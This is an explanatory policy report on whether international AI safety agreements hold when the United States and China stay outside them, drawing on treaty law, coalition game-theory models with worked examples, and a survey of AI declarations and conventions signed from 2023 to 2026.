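# Whether International AI Safety Agreements Hold When Leading AI Powers Stay Outside

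## Background: what it means to stay outside an agreement, and what it means for one to hold

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of the signatories, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

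An international AI safety agreement is a commitment between governments about how they will test, limit or monitor AI that could do serious harm, or warn each other about it. Such agreements mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models. Other governments can still agree among themselves, which raises the separate questions of whether their agreement survives without the two leading states and whether it makes anyone safer. The answers depend on what "outside" and "hold" mean, so this section starts with the law of treaties.

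### How an agreement comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organizations, through which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, international law applies basically the same rules to documents titled "convention", "protocol" or "agreement" as to those titled "treaty".

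Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its form and content, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature in these cases as a way to authenticate the text and show that a state is willing to continue the process. A state that signs must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

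A signatory is a state that has signed a treaty. It becomes a party by ratifying the treaty, which means consenting to be bound by it, usually after some domestic approval. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree, which is a large part of why presidents have signed treaties that the country never ratified. A state that did not sign in time can often become a party by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

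A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force, which for most treaties happens only after a certain number of states have ratified. One state's ratification may therefore have no effect for a while. A guide to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* compares a treaty to a contract, in force only for states that have consented to it. Ratifications by other governments, however many, cannot bind the United States or China.

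Parties can also leave an agreement, and many treaties contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and then requires twelve months' notice. The notice period gives the other members time to decide whether to leave too, and the departing government time to change its mind.

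A political declaration involves little of this. Governments often choose the form because they want to state aims without taking on legal duties, as they did in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But a document called a declaration can still be a treaty if the parties intended to bind themselves, and the United Nations Treaty Collection counts the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong as one. The Paris Call has no ratification procedure, and chief executives signed it alongside heads of government. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as open to new endorsements, which is why early lists have six states and later ones nine.

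A government can join or abandon a declaration quickly. If it loses interest, it can stop sending officials to the meetings without giving notice, and its name stays on the declaration. This makes it much harder to judge whether a declaration has survived than whether a treaty has, because each exit from a treaty leaves a dated document.

### Four ways of being outside

An outsider is a state that is not a party to a treaty or has not signed a declaration. States end up outside an agreement in different ways, and the remaining members have reason to react differently to each.

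Some states never sign an agreement, as with the United States and China and the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Such a state has no obligations under the agreement, though it may follow some of the rules for its own reasons. The members joined knowing that it would be absent, so if they thought the agreement was worth having without it, its absence alone gives them no new reason to leave.

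Other states sign a treaty but do not ratify it, as the United States and China did with the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Members can still hope that a new government will ratify. In the meantime, the signatory has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it may follow the main rule in practice. But it may also go decades without ratifying, which does serious damage if the treaty cannot enter into force without it.

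Leaving an agreement is, in theory, more disruptive than never joining. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, the other parties lost a member whose participation they had counted on when they set their own commitments. Any member that had joined on condition that the United States took part could then reconsider its own membership. Whether members actually do so has to be checked against the historical record.

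An outsider can also work against an agreement by punishing those who cooperate with it, pressing members to leave, or setting up a rival. American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court are an example. A state can combine opposition with any of the other three positions, since it may oppose a treaty that it never signed or one that it has just left. Passive absence may leave members with less benefit than they hoped for, but opposition is the only one of the four positions in which the outsider's actions make membership itself more burdensome. Members may respond by giving in or by uniting more closely.

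### Why the United States and China count as the leading AI states

The United States has a very large financial lead over China in AI. Private AI investment came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude Chinese state funding, but the revenue gap is also large. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI.

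Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power (compute) delivered since 2022 for training and running AI models has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, states that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would amount to roughly a third of the country's compute, but the range is wide.

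The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to state because it depends so much on the test. In March 2026 Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage means little in itself, but a 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

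The gap is much wider on another test, the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported in December that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. No Chinese model was in the top ten. The change is partly due to the test. Artificial Analysis revised it in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the earlier version. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks the revision exposed a difference that older benchmarks had hidden. The newer index is probably the better guide for questions of safety, because the Paris Call lists growing autonomy and loss of control among the risks, and a vote on which of two answers reads better measures little of either.

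China can still be classed as a leader despite being this far behind. The rest of the world combined has more compute than China (some 18%), but that share is split among many countries, and Epoch AI describes the United States and China as "far ahead of everyone else". China also has an unusual number of capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models, including a food-delivery firm that trained one entirely on Chinese chips. An agreement would therefore need to reach only a handful of companies in the United States but many more in China.

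States such as France, Canada and Japan are middle powers in AI. They have economic and diplomatic weight, and some have AI companies of their own, but they do not lead at the frontier. A few states have leverage over the supply of chips. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Netherlands builds the machines that print the chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment.

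### One leading state outside, or both

By these figures, "without a leading AI state" covers at least three situations. Both the United States and China may be outside, as with the Paris Call. If only China were outside, the agreement would cover the home of every model in the current top ten and most of the world's compute. If only the United States were outside, it would cover perhaps a tenth of the compute and none of the top ten models.

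The politics also differ. If only one of the two stays outside, the other may ask for exemptions or refuse deep commitments, because its rival remains free to do what members have promised not to do. (A deep commitment is one that requires members to depart far from what they would have done anyway.) If both stay outside, the members have less to restrain, and this pressure is weaker because none of them is competing closely with the outsiders for the lead.

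Some agreements are designed to exclude a particular state. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times story relayed in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. China's absence can hardly weaken such an agreement and may be what keeps its members together. Its survival would therefore not be evidence about safety agreements whose members want China to join.

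### Three tests of holding

"The treaty held" can mean three different things.

*Members stay.* No party withdraws, and the signatories ratify. For a declaration, the nearest equivalent is that governments keep attending meetings and doing the work they promised. This is the easiest test to apply and also the easiest to pass, since a government that finds an agreement useless may still see no reason to leave it.

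An agreement can hold in the sense that its members do what the text requires. A high rate of compliance is impressive only if the agreement requires members to change what they do, because they would all comply with a promise to carry on as before.

*The danger falls.* The harm the agreement was meant to prevent becomes less likely or less severe than it would have been without the agreement. Comparing the danger with its past level could mislead, because AI models are becoming more capable every few months. The danger could be higher in 2028 than in 2026 even if an agreement had done a great deal of good.

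A treaty can fully pass the first two tests and achieve almost nothing on the third. In a hypothetical case, developers around the world carry out 100 very large training runs a year with no outside safety review: 75 in the United States, 20 in China and 5 in a group of ten middle powers. The ten conclude a treaty that forbids such runs on their territory. All ten ratify it, none withdraws, and inspectors find no violations. The five runs stop, but three of the companies then rent data centers in the United States and continue there. The number of unreviewed runs worldwide falls only from 100 to 98 a year.

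The arithmetic can be written as a product:

reduction in danger = *s* × *c* × (1 − *l*)

*s* is the members' share of the dangerous activity, *c* is the fraction of it that they cut, and *l* is the leakage, the fraction of that cut that reappears in countries outside. In the example this gives 0.05 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, or 2%. If the United States joined and nothing else changed, *s* would be 0.80 and the reduction 32%. If China joined instead, *s* would be 0.25 and the reduction 10%. Leakage would differ across the three cases, since it depends on how attractive the remaining outsiders are as places to build. Still, the comparison shows why perfect compliance by small members cannot make up for a low *s*.

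The formula also treats every run as equally dangerous and counts only the total. That suits harms that accumulate, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks. It suits loss of control much less well, because a single reckless project might be enough to cause it. A treaty that removed 80 runs out of 100 could leave most of the danger in place if the worst project were among the other 20. The formula can also understate a treaty's effect. If the ten members developed a good method of safety review, and American companies adopted it because their customers or insurers asked for it, the danger would fall in places where the treaty has no legal force, but *s* would not include any of that reduction.

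## The coalition model: why states join, why they leave, and what a large absentee changes

The ten middle powers in the last example all signed their treaty and stayed in it. Real governments might not, because a state can often benefit from the safety that others provide without contributing anything itself. Economists call this free riding and have studied it mostly in pollution treaties. No court or police force can make a state join such a treaty or remain in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member does at least as well inside as it would by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analyzed two models of such treaties. In both models, the treaties can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the problem.

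### Why at most three identical states join

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) sets out the simplest version of the coalition model for climate policy, which has two stages. First, every state decides whether to join. Then the members together choose the terms that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

Every state carries on some harmful activity, such as burning fossil fuels, and can cut it back. A state cuts a little even with no agreement, since it suffers part of the harm itself. Let *x* be any cut beyond that level. Compared with having no agreement, a state's payoff is

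payoff = *c* × (the other states' cuts, added up) − *b* × *x*² / 2

Here *c* is what a state gains from each unit another state cuts, and *b* sets the cost of its own cut, minus what it gains from that cut. This net cost rises with the square of the cut, so cutting twice as much costs four times as much.

An outsider chooses *x* = 0. In a coalition of *m* states, each unit that a member cuts raises its partners' total payoff by (*m* − 1) × *c*, and the last unit lowers the member's own payoff by *b* × *x*. The coalition's combined payoff is largest when these two amounts are equal, which gives *x* = (*m* − 1) × *c* / *b*. Each member therefore cuts more in a larger coalition.

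When *b* and *c* are both 1, each member of a coalition of four cuts 3, which costs it 4.5, and gains 9 from its three partners' cuts, so its payoff is 4.5. If one member leaves, the other three cut only 2 each, but the leaver gains 6 without cutting anything itself, so it is better off leaving. In a coalition of three, a member's payoff is 2 whether it stays or leaves.

| Members | Each member cuts | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
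|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In general, a state that leaves a coalition of *m* members saves the cost of its own cut, (*m* − 1)² / 2, but loses one unit of cutting from each of its *m* − 1 former partners, because they now have one fewer partner to consider. The saving is greater than the loss when *m* − 1 is more than 2, so no coalition of more than three holds together. This limit is the same for any values of *b* and *c*, since the saving and the loss are both proportional to *c*² / *b*, so making the problem twice as harmful would not add a member.

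Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A coalition of three meets both conditions, because a member would get a payoff of 2 whether it stayed or left, and a fourth state's payoff would fall from 6 to 4.5 if it joined. Harstad also counts a coalition of two as an equilibrium, since a third state would gain nothing by joining.

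Nobody punishes the leaver in this model. Its former partners carry on, and each of them does a little less than before.

### What changes when one state is large

If all states are identical, it makes no difference which one is absent. To represent a leading state, suppose that three small states each gain 1 from every unit that another state cuts, and a large one gains 4, perhaps because it has four times as many people to protect. All four have the same cost of cutting (*b* = 1). Under the best terms for the group, each member cuts by the sum of its partners' gains per unit. If all four join, each small state cuts 6 (4 + 1 + 1) and the large state cuts 3 (1 + 1 + 1). If the large state stays out, each small state cuts only 2 (1 + 1).

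| Who is inside | Each small member cuts | Large state cuts | Payoff of each small member | Payoff of the large state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small states | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| All four | 6 | 3 | −3 | 67.5 |
| The large state and two small ones | 5 | 2 | −5.5 | 38 |

The large state's payoff rises from 24 to 67.5 when it joins. Each small state's payoff falls to −3, which is worse than with no agreement, because the small states have to cut deeply for a partner that values their restraint far more than they do and gives them only 3 units in return. A small state that left the group of four would get 12 instead. Without side payments, the large state cannot be part of any stable coalition under these assumptions.

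Side payments help, but not enough to keep all four states together. The large state could pay each small state 5, making the small states as well off as in the agreement of three, and still have 52.5 left. But once inside, a small state could get 12 by leaving, so keeping all three would take payments of 15 each, or 45 in total. That would leave the large state with 22.5, a little less than the 24 it gets outside. A coalition of the large state and two small ones can hold. The large state pays each partner 10.5, which raises the partner's payoff to the 5 it would get by leaving, and keeps 17 for itself, compared with 8 outside.

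If the large state stays out altogether, the three small states are back in the textbook case and can sustain an agreement, but the total cut falls from 21 units to 6. The absence of a large state that cares about the problem therefore removes most of the agreement's depth, but it need not drive out any other members.

This is true only if the members can change their terms. Suppose the treaty had fixed the small states' cuts at 6 each and the large state then left. Each small state would bear a cost of 18 and gain 12 from the other two, so it would be better off with no treaty. A treaty whose obligations assume a large member therefore needs a way to revise them if that member leaves.

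### A large state that sees little harm

A leading state may also care very little about the problem. Suppose the large state gains nothing from anyone's restraint but does four times as much of the harmful activity as a small state, so a cut of a given size costs it a quarter as much. The small states then cut 2 each whether or not it joins, because its membership adds nothing to the benefits they take into account. As a member, the large state would cut 12, so its absence lowers the total cut from 18 to 6.

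The large state would lose 18 and gain nothing by joining on those terms, so it will join only if it is paid. Each small state would have a payoff of 14 before paying its share of 6, leaving it with 8, compared with 2 if the large state stays out. But a small state that left the other two to pay would get 10, so the difficulty becomes getting the small states to pay. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) describes a similar problem in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Rich countries paid poorer ones to cut their emissions, and the hard part of cooperation became getting the rich countries to pay.

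*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models countries joining and leaving a coalition one at a time. In this model, a country that suffers no harm never gains by joining an existing coalition, and the only stable coalitions are pairs of countries that do suffer harm. The paper then adds a penalty for leaving, such as a damaged reputation. In its example, with three vulnerable countries and one invulnerable one, the coalition of all four is stable if the penalty is at least 1.424. The invulnerable country would gain exactly that much by leaving, which is nearly a third of its payoff outside the coalition (4.5).

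However, the pairs remain stable too, so a penalty for leaving can keep a broad coalition together but does little to help one form. Under the example's probabilities, the countries reach the full coalition only about 19% of the time, when the invulnerable country happens to sign first. A government that suffers no harm seems to have little reason to do that.

### When outsiders react to what members do

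The model so far has assumed that outsiders behave the same way whatever members do. In practice, outsiders may pollute more when members cut their pollution. Barrett gives two reasons. If each additional unit of pollution does more damage than the one before, members' cuts reduce the damage from any further unit, so outsiders have less reason to cut. Production can also move to countries outside the agreement, which is called leakage. Outsiders may instead cut too, for example if members' efforts make cutting cheaper for everyone.

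Even a modest reaction matters, because the coalition of three was only just stable. Suppose states that never join add back a quarter of what the members cut, and the members keep to the same terms. The three members cut 6 units in total, outsiders add back 1.5, and each member's payoff drops from 2 to 0.5. A member that left would get 1.5, so the coalition breaks up. If outsiders added back more than a third of the cuts, the members would be better off with no agreement.

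If the outsiders instead matched a quarter of the members' cuts, each of the three members would get 3.5 by staying and 2.5 by leaving. A coalition of four would also hold, but only barely, since each member would get 7.5 whether it stayed or left. Outsiders' reactions can therefore determine whether members stay, in addition to directly affecting the danger.

Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, work through an example of Barrett's 1994 model in which outsiders do react. The example has ten identical countries, and coalition members act first. The stable coalition has five members, more than in the simple model, but it achieves very little. Every country starts with an emissions cut of 8.6. Each member raises its cut to 9.7, and each outsider lowers its cut to 7.7, which undoes about three quarters of the members'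 extra effort. The world's total cut rises only from 85.7 to 87.1, against 98.4 if all ten cooperated.

Coalitions of two, three or four would do even worse in this example, leaving total cuts lower than with no agreement. Members move first, so they can cut less and rely on non-members to make up part of the difference. An agreement among a few states can therefore be worse than none, even for the problem it addresses.

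### Why real agreements have more than three members

Real environmental treaties are usually larger than this. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, put the average agreement at 25 countries, and more than three quarters of agreements have more than five. Shallow terms may explain some of the gap. If members agree to do only a fraction *f* of what would be best for the group, the same arithmetic as before shows that a coalition is internally stable up to a size of 1 + 2/*f*. Five states can hold together if they do half of what would be best, and 21 can if they do a tenth.

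In each of these cases, every member of the largest stable coalition cuts 2 units, as in the coalition of three, so the total cut rises with membership, from 6 to 10 to 42. Modest terms can therefore be the better choice. But full membership does not then show that free riding has stopped because, as Barrett points out, every country with a stake can be a party to a treaty while all of them do too little.

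Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, show that the limit of three members also depends on an assumption about costs. It holds if each extra unit of emissions cuts costs more than the last and the increase is steady or gets steeper. If the cost of an extra unit rises and then levels off, a stable coalition can be any size. One more member may then lead the others to cut much more, so a state has more to lose by leaving.

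The clearest case is a step that states either take or do not take. In one of Karp and Simon's examples, the step costs a state a fixed amount and brings a gain of 1 to every state, including the one that takes it. If the cost is 9.5, a coalition will act only if it has at least ten members. With exactly ten, each member ends up with 0.5, and none leaves because the other nine would then stop acting. Treaties can create a similar situation by setting a minimum participation threshold. However, large coalitions form only where the step is costly, and with ten members the cost uses up nearly all of each member's gain.

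A large state's absence would weaken an agreement on adjustable limits, but it prevents an all-or-nothing agreement altogether. With the same large state of weight 4 and three small ones, the four together gain 7 from each step, so a step that costs the state taking it 6.5 is worth taking. The large state can pay each small state 2.5 to cover its loss and still come out 2 ahead, and no member gains by leaving. Without the large state, the other three together gain only 3 from each step, which is less than it costs, so they do nothing.

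#### When leaving has larger consequences

In the basic model, a state that leaves expects everyone else to stay. If it expects further departures, leaving is less attractive. Suppose states can leave but cannot return. A member of a coalition of five gets 8. If it left, it would get 12 as long as the other four stayed together, but a coalition of four is not stable. Another state would leave, only three would remain, and the first leaver would end up with 6. So a coalition of five is stable. A coalition of six is not, because if one state left, the other five would stay together and the leaver would gain.

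Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, find that full cooperation is possible among 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 states, but not among the numbers in between. Their game is somewhat different, since states that stay out can form their own coalitions. If those states had to remain alone, the next size after 8 would be 12, not 13. Its agreements are also binding, so a state can commit itself to staying out before the others decide.

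With four states, the first to move stays out because it knows that the other three will cooperate anyway. It gets 9.5, compared with 8 if all four cooperated. The other three get 5.5 each, still more than the 3.5 they would get with no cooperation. With five states, the first mover joins, because the other four would not all cooperate without it. This implies that the more certain an agreement is to go ahead without a leading state, the more that state gains by staying out.

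Members can also discourage a state from staying out by agreeing only for a short time. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, set out in Harstad's lecture notes, states choose how much to emit and how much to invest in clean technology. A state that expects new negotiations soon will invest little, because better technology would mean having to accept a tighter limit. Long agreements avoid this problem. But if a state that everyone expected to join stays out, the others may sign for one period only and wait for it to come back. They invest less in the meantime, which hurts the absent state too and so gives it less reason to stay out.

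The size of the coalition this can support depends on the cost of investing in technology relative to the cost of using less energy. If states value next period's payoffs at 90% of today's, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members when the ratio of the two costs is 1, but only four when it is 2. The threat also works only if the remaining members believe the absent state will return and think it worth waiting for. If they expect a leading state to stay out for good, they have no reason to sign a short agreement. In his 2024 chapter, Harstad reports that coalitions are small again in a version of the model where short agreements do not discourage investment.

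States that deal with one another year after year can also threaten to stop cooperating if anyone defects. In theory, sufficiently patient states can sustain any feasible outcome this way. Barrett objects that carrying out the threat would hurt the states that made it, so they would be tempted to renegotiate instead. If renegotiation is possible, full cooperation may fail with as few as three states. He adds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because deterring free riders then takes penalties too severe to be credible.

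#### Several agreements side by side

Nearly all of these models allow only one agreement at a time. Harstad calls this unreasonable because several small coalitions can exist side by side. With twelve identical states in the basic model, one coalition of three cuts 6 units, and four such coalitions cut 24. No state gains by leaving its coalition or moving to another. All twelve together would cut 132, but they would not stay together. Osmani and Tol find that two agreements do far better than one when there are few countries and the damage is high.

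A state outside one agreement may have obligations under another. The United States and China could agree with each other to limit some uses of AI while middle powers kept a separate treaty. Neither leading state would belong to the middle powers' treaty, but both would be bound by the limits they had agreed to.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI safety

The lack of an enforcer carries over, and so does the temptation to free ride, at least for dangers that cross borders. If a treaty made it less likely that someone would use AI to create a pandemic, people in non-member countries would be safer too.

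Members of an AI agreement can keep some of its benefits to themselves, such as warnings about incidents and the results of safety tests. States have little reason to free ride on these benefits, since they lose them by leaving. The absence of the United States and China does not change that incentive, but it may leave members with less to share, because American and Chinese companies build most of the models.

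Unlike the identical states in the model, real states would also give up very different amounts by restraining AI development. Most middle powers have few or no companies at the frontier, so they would lose little by giving up the most dangerous kinds of development. This should make it easy for them to stay in an agreement, but it also means they have little such development to cut.

Harm from fraud adds up unit by unit, as emissions do, so members would benefit from their own cuts even if a leading state made none. Loss of control may not work this way. If it does not, restraint by the members would bring them little benefit while a leading state remained unrestrained, and the problem would be close to the all-or-nothing case, in which the small states do nothing without the large one.

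Compliance is another difficulty. According to Osmani and Tol, Barrett's model assumes that everyone can observe each country's emissions cuts immediately and at no cost. Governments cannot observe each other's AI training runs so easily. These models also assume that members keep their promises once they join. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which builds on the same convention, describes a signed coalition as acting like a single rational player and calls this a decision that "deserves separate scrutiny". An AI treaty could lose much of its effect through quiet violations even if nobody formally left.

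The coalition model's assumption that an outsider's gains do not hurt the members may be its worst fit for AI. A country that keeps emitting while others cut back saves money without gaining the power to dominate them. Continuing to develop AI might bring that power, which is why critics expect states to defect from AI agreements to get ahead in a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses this criticism with a model of two rival states or blocs.

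In that model, an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it restarts the race and brings the danger back for both sides. In the coalition game, by contrast, greater harm did not affect membership, because a state that left could count on the others to continue without it.

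## Declarations and conventions on AI made without the United States or China

Governments can usually attract more members to an agreement by asking less of each one. In the coalition model, 21 states stay in an agreement to do a tenth of what would be best for the group, but only three stay in an agreement to do all of it. Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth and breadth. If it holds for AI, agreements that leave out the leading states should at least be deeper than those that include them, since nobody had to weaken the terms to persuade the United States or China to join.

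### What an agreement gains and loses by asking little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that governments mostly sign treaties that require them to change little. High compliance with such treaties is therefore no evidence that states would also comply with treaties that require large changes. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states nearly always comply with their treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

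Agreements that require more of their members need stronger enforcement because a member gains more by breaking them. In the coalition model, doubling a cut quadruples its cost, so it also quadruples what a member gains by breaking its promise to make the cut.

Michael Finus and Stefan Maus argued more hopefully in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008) that less demanding terms can attract enough additional states to increase both total emissions cuts and total welfare.

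A simple example shows how far modest terms help a treaty, and how a leading state changes the calculation. Suppose ten states differ in how much restraint they will accept. The most reluctant will accept 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 10. A treaty sets one level for everybody, and every state willing to accept that level joins.

| Level of restraint | Members | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|
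| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The best treaty here has medium depth and loses about half of the possible members. If the state that will accept at most 2 units is a leading state that carries on 20 times as much of the dangerous activity as any other, its restraint counts 20 times as much. A treaty at level 2 then achieves 56 units, while one at level 5 still achieves 30 because the leading state stays out. In that case, it makes sense to keep the terms shallow enough for the leading state to join.

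But if the leading state will not join on any terms, a treaty at level 2 achieves only 16. Members who keep the terms shallow, hoping the leading state will eventually join, give up almost half of what they could have achieved on their own.

### Who has signed what

Governments have adopted many statements on AI since 2023. The most relevant ones are below.

| Text | Date | Governments that signed | United States | China |
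|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague | February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 and the EU | yes | yes |
| Military AI summit, Seoul | September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
| Council of Europe convention | open since September 2024 | 20 and the EU | signed, not ratified | no |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | about 60 | no | yes |
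| Military AI summit, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | no | no |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | more than 80 | yes | yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 21 and the European Commission | no | no |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 (9 on one list) | no | no |

The declarations that neither the United States nor China joined each have the support of between 6 and 35 governments. Those that at least one of them joined have about 60 or more, except for Bletchley, where Britain kept the guest list short. The absence of both leading states may explain why fewer governments joined, but the declarations also differ in what they require and in how many governments the hosts approached.

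### What both leading states were willing to sign

At Bletchley, the American and Chinese governments accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They and the other signatories agreed to study the risks and meet again, but no government had to test, limit or report anything.

The New Delhi declaration of 2026 has far more signatories and contains even less on safety. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that works on major AI risks, summed up the declaration in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The chakras are the declaration's seven pillars, one of which is to democratize access to AI resources. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the declaration,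 which is a strong sign that it is shallow.

The United States and China have gone a little further with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, takes this as a sign that the two governments are converging on a short list of catastrophic dangers. Neither government gives up much by making these promises, since both already want to keep control of their nuclear weapons and to keep terrorists away from powerful tools. Still, each promise addresses a specific danger, which the broad declarations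 do not.

### The Paris summit of 2025

France hosted a global AI summit in February 2025 and proposed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India, Japan, Canada and the European Union were among about 60 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

The United States and Britain objected for opposing reasons, so no single change to the text could have satisfied both. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

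The American refusal to sign the Paris statement does not seem to have led any signatory to withdraw, and governments kept attending the summits, with more than 80 sending delegations to New Delhi a year later. However, the statement listed priorities such as wider access, sustainability and trustworthy AI without obliging anyone to act on them, so governments had no obligations to escape by withdrawing.

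### Military AI, where the terms grew more concrete

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) offer a better test, because support from leading states was different at each of the three meetings. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a modest call to action, along with about 60 other governments. In Seoul in 2024, China did not endorse the "blueprint for action", and the number of endorsements hardly changed.

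Only 35 of the 85 governments at the February 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain, signed the declaration. The United States and China both declined. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine.

China's absence alone therefore made no visible difference. The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 is harder to interpret because two things changed. The United States withdrew its support, and the new document, though still not binding, contained more concrete policies. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised the summit, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing those policies, which fits the trade-off between depth and breadth. Some delegates pointed instead to strained relations between the United States and its European allies. Both explanations may be right, and one summit is too little evidence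 to tell how much each mattered.

By contrast, the main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, include the United States, China and Russia. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which all three countries belong. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. In 2023 they asked an expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, preferably before the end of 2025, and to report to a review conference in November 2026.

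Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In 2023, 152 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution on these weapons, while China abstained. In late 2025 the United States voted against a follow-up resolution, but more than 150 states still supported it. This suggests that very few states changed their votes along with the United States. But a General Assembly vote does not bind a state to give up any weapon, and governments that vote for a resolution may hesitate to join a treaty.

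### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty among these agreements is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess and reduce risks to them. Activities that protect national security are exempt. The convention could do some good against discriminatory or opaque government systems, but frontier AI is not its main focus.

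The convention is not in force, although several websites state that it is. It needs five ratifications, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one, with 21 signatories, on 23 October 2026. The European Union made that ratification on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified. China has not signed. Ten more states have signed since the start of 2025, among them Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, and no signatory has renounced the convention. This suggests that the American turn against AI governance in 2025 did not frighten other states away. But signing requires little of a state, and none has ratified in more than two years. American absence could explain the slow pace, but so could ordinary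 parliamentary delay or a lack of interest.

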